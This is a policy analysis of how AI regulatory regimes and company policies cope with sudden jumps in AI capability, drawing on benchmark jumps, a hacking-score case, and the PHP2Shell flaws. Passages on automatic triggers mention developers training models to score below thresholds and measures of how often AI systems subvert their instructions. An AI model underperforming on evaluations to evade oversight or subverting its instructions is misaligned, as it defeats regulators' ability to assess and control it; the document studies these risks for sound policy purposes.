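Anthropic went beyond its written policy on 30 November. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents such measures as first steps towards rules he wants Congress to adopt. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

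Neither the law nor the policy required any of this, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Company leaders who want to tighten a voluntary regime can evidently do so very quickly, and they can end the pause just as quickly.

The delay may have little effect on the industry as a whole. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and other companies' work continue during the delay. The estimate comes from a model and could be well off, but it supports Anthropic's argument that one developer alone can't do much to slow frontier development.

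The delay could still be useful, because six more weeks of security work could make Anthropic's next model harder to steal or misuse, whatever its rivals do. Amodei also believes that visible safety practices spread because job candidates tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. His evidence is his own experience of recruitment, and a practice that delays training by six weeks may spread less easily than one that causes little disruption.

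Amodei opposes a full halt to AI development, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside companies, as well as speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A binding limit on every developer would avoid much of the collective action problem, at least within the United States.

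### Three federal bills

Members of Congress had made three major proposals for frontier AI by 4 December 2026, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. The speeds in this table are inferred from what the new regulator could decide without returning to Congress.

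| Proposal | Strictness | Revision speed |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Lightest of the three: no binding federal safety standards, but a power to block dangerous models | Quick for individual models; binding standards would probably need a new law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Strict: advanced models need approval before release | Quick, if the regulator can change what it asks for from one approval to the next |
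| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Strictest: evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Slow to start, then potentially quick |

Even the FRONTIER Act would give officials a standby power to block a model, which officials in California and New York lack. The power's effect would depend on how much evidence the regulator needed to use it, because without binding standards a company could argue that it had broken no rule.

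Like export licensing, the MONITOR Act would let officials respond to new products case by case. But the regulator would have to decide on every advanced model, so a shortage of qualified staff could delay harmless releases or turn approval into a formality.

The draft SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, comes closest to Amodei's principles. Its limits on capability growth could work like the adaptive speed limits that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In that period, METR's time horizon would grow about sixfold if it doubled every seven months, and more than 20-fold if it doubled every four.

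A new AI regulator could write general rules quickly only if it had an exemption like the one BIS has for export controls. Without one, those rules could take years, and the regulator would have to rely on decisions about individual models. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could keep collecting their reports in the meantime.

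## How each kind of regime copes when AI capability jumps

The federal bills would let officials block a dangerous model, but they first have to find out it is dangerous. A capability jump makes this harder, because the evidence behind the rules no longer describes what companies are releasing. People stay exposed to the danger until officials have reacted and firms have complied, and faster rulemaking shortens only part of that time.

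### Four delays between a jump and a response

| Delay | Begins when | Ends when | Does faster rulemaking shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | AI gains a new ability | Officials have credible evidence of it | No |
| Deciding | Officials have that evidence | They choose what to do | Only indirectly |
| Taking effect | Officials have chosen | The new requirement binds firms | Yes |
| Complying | The requirement binds firms | Firms have done what it demands | No |

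Developers usually notice a jump in capability first, because they use their models internally before selling them. In 2025, American and British government institutes tested models only before outside release and had no way to track what companies ran internally, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025). The paper recommends testing internal models continuously and interviewing technical staff. California's reports on internal use now fill a little of this gap.

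Most of the delay over peer-to-peer lending came while officials were deciding. Quick procedures may indirectly shorten that stage, since officials can act on weaker evidence if they can undo a mistake next month. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that rapid progress could also push officials into hasty restrictions that are too broad or that nobody can enforce.

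Delegated acts and BIS's exemption from consultation let decisions take effect sooner, but they don't help firms comply. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, and that protecting a model from the best-funded hackers would take years. A regulator could issue a security standard overnight and still wait until 2029 for developers to meet it. In the margin-and-cycle model, officials notice a jump at once and firms comply on the first day, so real exposure is longer than the model's figures.

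### Two jumps in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that puts an AI system into interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. When the test came out in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%. In November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The rise took eight months, about as long as it took the EU to pass the Digital Omnibus.

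These scores probably exaggerate how suddenly the underlying ability appeared. A model can improve a great deal while its score stays near zero, until it solves its first environment. The puzzles aren't dangerous either. But a regulator that relied on this test would have seen almost nothing in March and a nearly solved benchmark by autumn.

The other jump is in hacking, which regulators do worry about. In October the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose predecessor had scored 33% on a hacking test. The new model scored 90.5% before Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training and 81% afterwards, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but the model still scored far higher than its predecessor.

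The two models share a base and differ mainly in later training (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Officials watching for a new base model would therefore have had little warning.

Jumps may become more common if AI speeds up AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. A 1% improvement in algorithms would have to raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, counting the help that researchers get from more capable models. They roughly estimate that this requires each one-point rise on a general index of AI capability to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and it seems to be rising. The data are very uncertain, but they give regulators no reason to expect progress to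 slow.

### How little time the PHP flaws left

PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, in code that nearly every request to a website passes through. With one flaw, if a request hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could treat half-prepared data as valid, which let an attacker run commands on the server without logging in.

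The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the history up to the release. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) record the attacks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Developers find the first signs of the memory problem after an outside audit |
| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif begins a new audit |
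| 11 August | Calif reports a way to take over servers, and OpenAI separately reports the same cause |
| 17 October | First reported attack attempts |
| 20 October | The flaws' reference numbers leak |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes |
| 28 October | An attacker first breaks into one of GreyNoise's decoy servers |

PHP's developers went through the same four delays as a regulator. They saw the problem in 2024 but knew of no working attack. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, an engineer who took part in that year's audit recalls that the auditors filed one of the related problems as only a crash. Two years later, three teams turned the same defect into a working attack within six weeks, although the code had not changed.

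The security team took many months to decide because every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking other people's software, and because the team worked by consensus and feared making the wrong choice. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure", and the team is now moving towards majority votes.

PHP's developers took 71 days to release fixes after Calif demonstrated an attack. The fixes changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, according to Pearlman (2026) in *PHP2Shell*. Website owners then had to install the update, and Arghire reports that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. A month later, the developers patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from a gap in the October fixes, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

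Website owners got fixes at most about a day after the leak, and someone had apparently started attacking before either. By 26 October one group of monitors had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses. But most confirmed break-ins were on decoys. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the US government. The known damage so far is much smaller than people feared, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted.

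It may have gone well mainly because defenders looked first. Calif found its attack with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI hosts. OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day, so an attacker with a comparable model could probably have found it too. Website owners would then have had no warning, and attacks would already have been under way during the 71 days the developers needed.

### A dangerous model that anyone can download

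Suppose a large developer publishes the weights of a new model on 1 March 2027. The developer has run the tests it promised and broken no rule. On 1 April, outside researchers show that the model can give serious help with cyberattacks when someone connects it to the right software. The developer does business in the United States, the EU and China, and all the laws now scheduled to apply are in force.

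The table separates durations documented in earlier cases from estimates of what would happen here. The estimates start from 1 April, so they exclude the month it took to notice.

| Regime | Documented durations | Inferred response |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (strict, slow) | 3–6 months for objections to a delegated act; 8 months for the 2026 amendment | Weeks to months for an order to the developer; 8 months or more for a new duty on later models |
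| China's AI measures (strict, quick) | 4–12 months from draft to force | Days for an order to Chinese apps that offer the model; at least 4 months for a new measure |
| US export controls (strict, quick) | Some rules bind on the day of release; 17 months to restrict the H20 chip | Days to months for a control on later models, if BIS decides that its powers reach them |
| California (lenient, slow) | 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | No order; a new duty in January 2028 from an ordinary bill passed in 2027 |
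| New York (lenient, perhaps quick) | 72 hours to report an incident; 14 weeks to amend the act | No order; several months for a new rule |
| Company frameworks (lenient, quick) | 1–16 months between versions | Days to change the plan for the next release |
| MONITOR Act (strict, perhaps quick; not law) | None | Refusal before release if testers find the ability; otherwise weeks to tighten later approvals |

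California's reporting deadline may not even apply, because a demonstration by researchers would probably not count as an incident.

None of these responses, however quick, deletes the copies that people downloaded in March. In the margin-and-cycle model, a new rule ends the exposure, but here the exposure continues for as long as the copies are useful to attackers.

Speed still has some value. An early order could make websites stop distributing the files, though this would hinder casual users more than determined ones. A quick rule could also stop the developer from publishing an even stronger model in the summer. But most of the protection would have to come from software companies fixing the flaws before attackers found them. Governments could help with money and staff, which would probably do more good in April than a new AI rule.

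A strict requirement written in advance could have prevented the problem, for example by making the developer pass an outside hacking test before it published the weights. But it would also burden every open release, including the harmless ones that researchers and small companies depend on. It would have worked only if the testers had tried the same software the researchers used in April.

### The same model on the developer's own servers

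Now suppose the developer never publishes the weights, so customers can use the model only through the developer's servers. The developer can add filters or switch the model off within hours, without waiting for any official. If it does, the differences between the regimes hardly matter.

Regulators' powers matter a lot if the company refuses to restrict the model, perhaps because its customers rely on it and the company thinks the researchers are exaggerating. The Commission could order the company to restrict the model, and Chinese regulators could remove the service from their market. California's officials would have to persuade the company. An order after two weeks would mean 94% less exposure than a new rule after eight months. For a hosted model, most of the harm therefore depends on how quickly regulators respond, though attackers would still know about any flaws they had already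 found with it.

Withdrawal also helps only for a limited time, because others catch up. Entrants in ARC Prize's yearly competition must publish their solutions, and the best entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). That result came within weeks of OpenAI's 70.3%. It doesn't show that open systems have caught up in general, because contest entries are specialised and competitors don't face quite the same test as commercial models.

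Real releases can fall between the two versions of the hypothetical. Moonshot at first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own apps and servers, and promised to release the weights by 4 November, 11 days after its announcement. A regulator could still have stopped the release of the weights during those 11 days. Calif took 12 days from starting its PHP audit to reporting an attack, so skilled testers might just about find a serious problem in that time, but officials would have no time left to decide how to respond.

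### Standby powers

A standby power removes most of the delay before a decision takes effect. The clearest AI example is Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, often after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It can then discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding commitments. If that fails, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

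The Commission has been able to enforce these provisions only since August 2026, so nobody knows how long an evaluation would take in an emergency. A developer also can't fully recall open weights, because it doesn't know who has copied its files.

Officials can also hold such a power and not use it, as the lending cases showed. Part of the problem is how much evidence they need. Clymer and colleagues support new powers of rapid intervention where it is "clearly critical to safety", but danger is seldom clear early on. If PHP's developers had needed that level of proof, the 2024 warning would not have been enough, and they could not have acted until Calif demonstrated an attack. A lower standard would let officials act sooner but cause more false alarms. That seems acceptable for a two-week suspension of a hosted model, but not for a permanent ban.

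### Automatic triggers

Automatic triggers, like the ones Schrepel proposes for EU laws, are meant to remove the delay of waiting for an official to decide. The AI Act's compute threshold works roughly this way, since the extra duties presumptively apply to a model's provider once the model crosses it, even if nobody at the Commission has looked at the model.

Triggers based on test results are difficult to write, though they look more attractive than that threshold, which dates quickly. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's own harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with OpenAI's. A rule that took effect at 80% would have covered the model or missed it depending on the harness, a detail that few legislators would think to specify. ARC Prize also revised five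 of the metrics after the launch.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. The winning score in the competition on the older ARC-AGI-2 test rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Once most new models pass a test, a rule triggered by passing it applies to all of them and no longer helps officials identify the dangerous ones.

Developers can also train their models to score below a rule's threshold. If the law had required special security for any model that scored above 85% on Moonshot's hacking test, removing the cyberattack material would have lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from 90.5% to 81% and exempted it. This is partly a success, because the model became less dangerous. But a model that scores 81% may still help attackers a great deal, and the developer would have no reason to lower the score further.

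A trigger based on several measures would be harder to evade. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures for tracking how far AI has automated AI research, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. They argue that no single measure is reliable, but that some combinations would be alarming, such as companies using AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in its work. Many of these figures are commercially sensitive, so governments would need a confidential way to collect them.

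Some thresholds are too vague to use as triggers. Clymer and colleagues set one at the point where a company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by dismissing half its engineers and researchers. They describe their thresholds as tools for communication rather than triggers for action, and no inspector could check this one. A legislature that wants a trigger to last should probably name an authority to replace the test when it becomes outdated, and say what applies in the meantime.

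### Approval before release

Under an approval regime, regulators identify dangers and decide how to respond before the public is exposed. A slow regulator delays the product, but nobody outside the company faces the danger during the delay. China already requires a security assessment for AI services that could influence public opinion, and export licences from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) work on the same principle.

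When a country requires approval before release, developers and their customers bear the burden of delay. American drone operators once waited an average of 2.5 years for an air carrier certificate. A frontier model that waited that long would be obsolete by the time it was released, and companies might move their releases to countries with looser requirements. People there could then publish the weights, making the model available even in the country that required approval.

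The most serious weakness is that an approval test measures what a model can do on the day, with the tools the testers have. The auditors who filed PHP's flaw as a crash examined the right code, but the flaw became dangerous only when later researchers had better tools. A model's weights also stay the same after release, while people keep building better software around them. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points from a different harness without further training. A regulator that had approved it on the standard setup would have approved a much more capable system than the one it tested.

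A regulator can retest a hosted model and withdraw its approval, but it gets only one decision on open weights, so it would need to leave a wider safety margin for them. For example, it could give testers the best available harness and let them retrain the model. It could also require developers to host a model for three months before publishing the weights. Outsiders would then have time to find what the official testers missed, and officials would have several weeks to act on it. Moonshot's schedule left 11 days for both. Attackers could also use the hosted model during those months, but the developer could watch for misuse and cut off their access.
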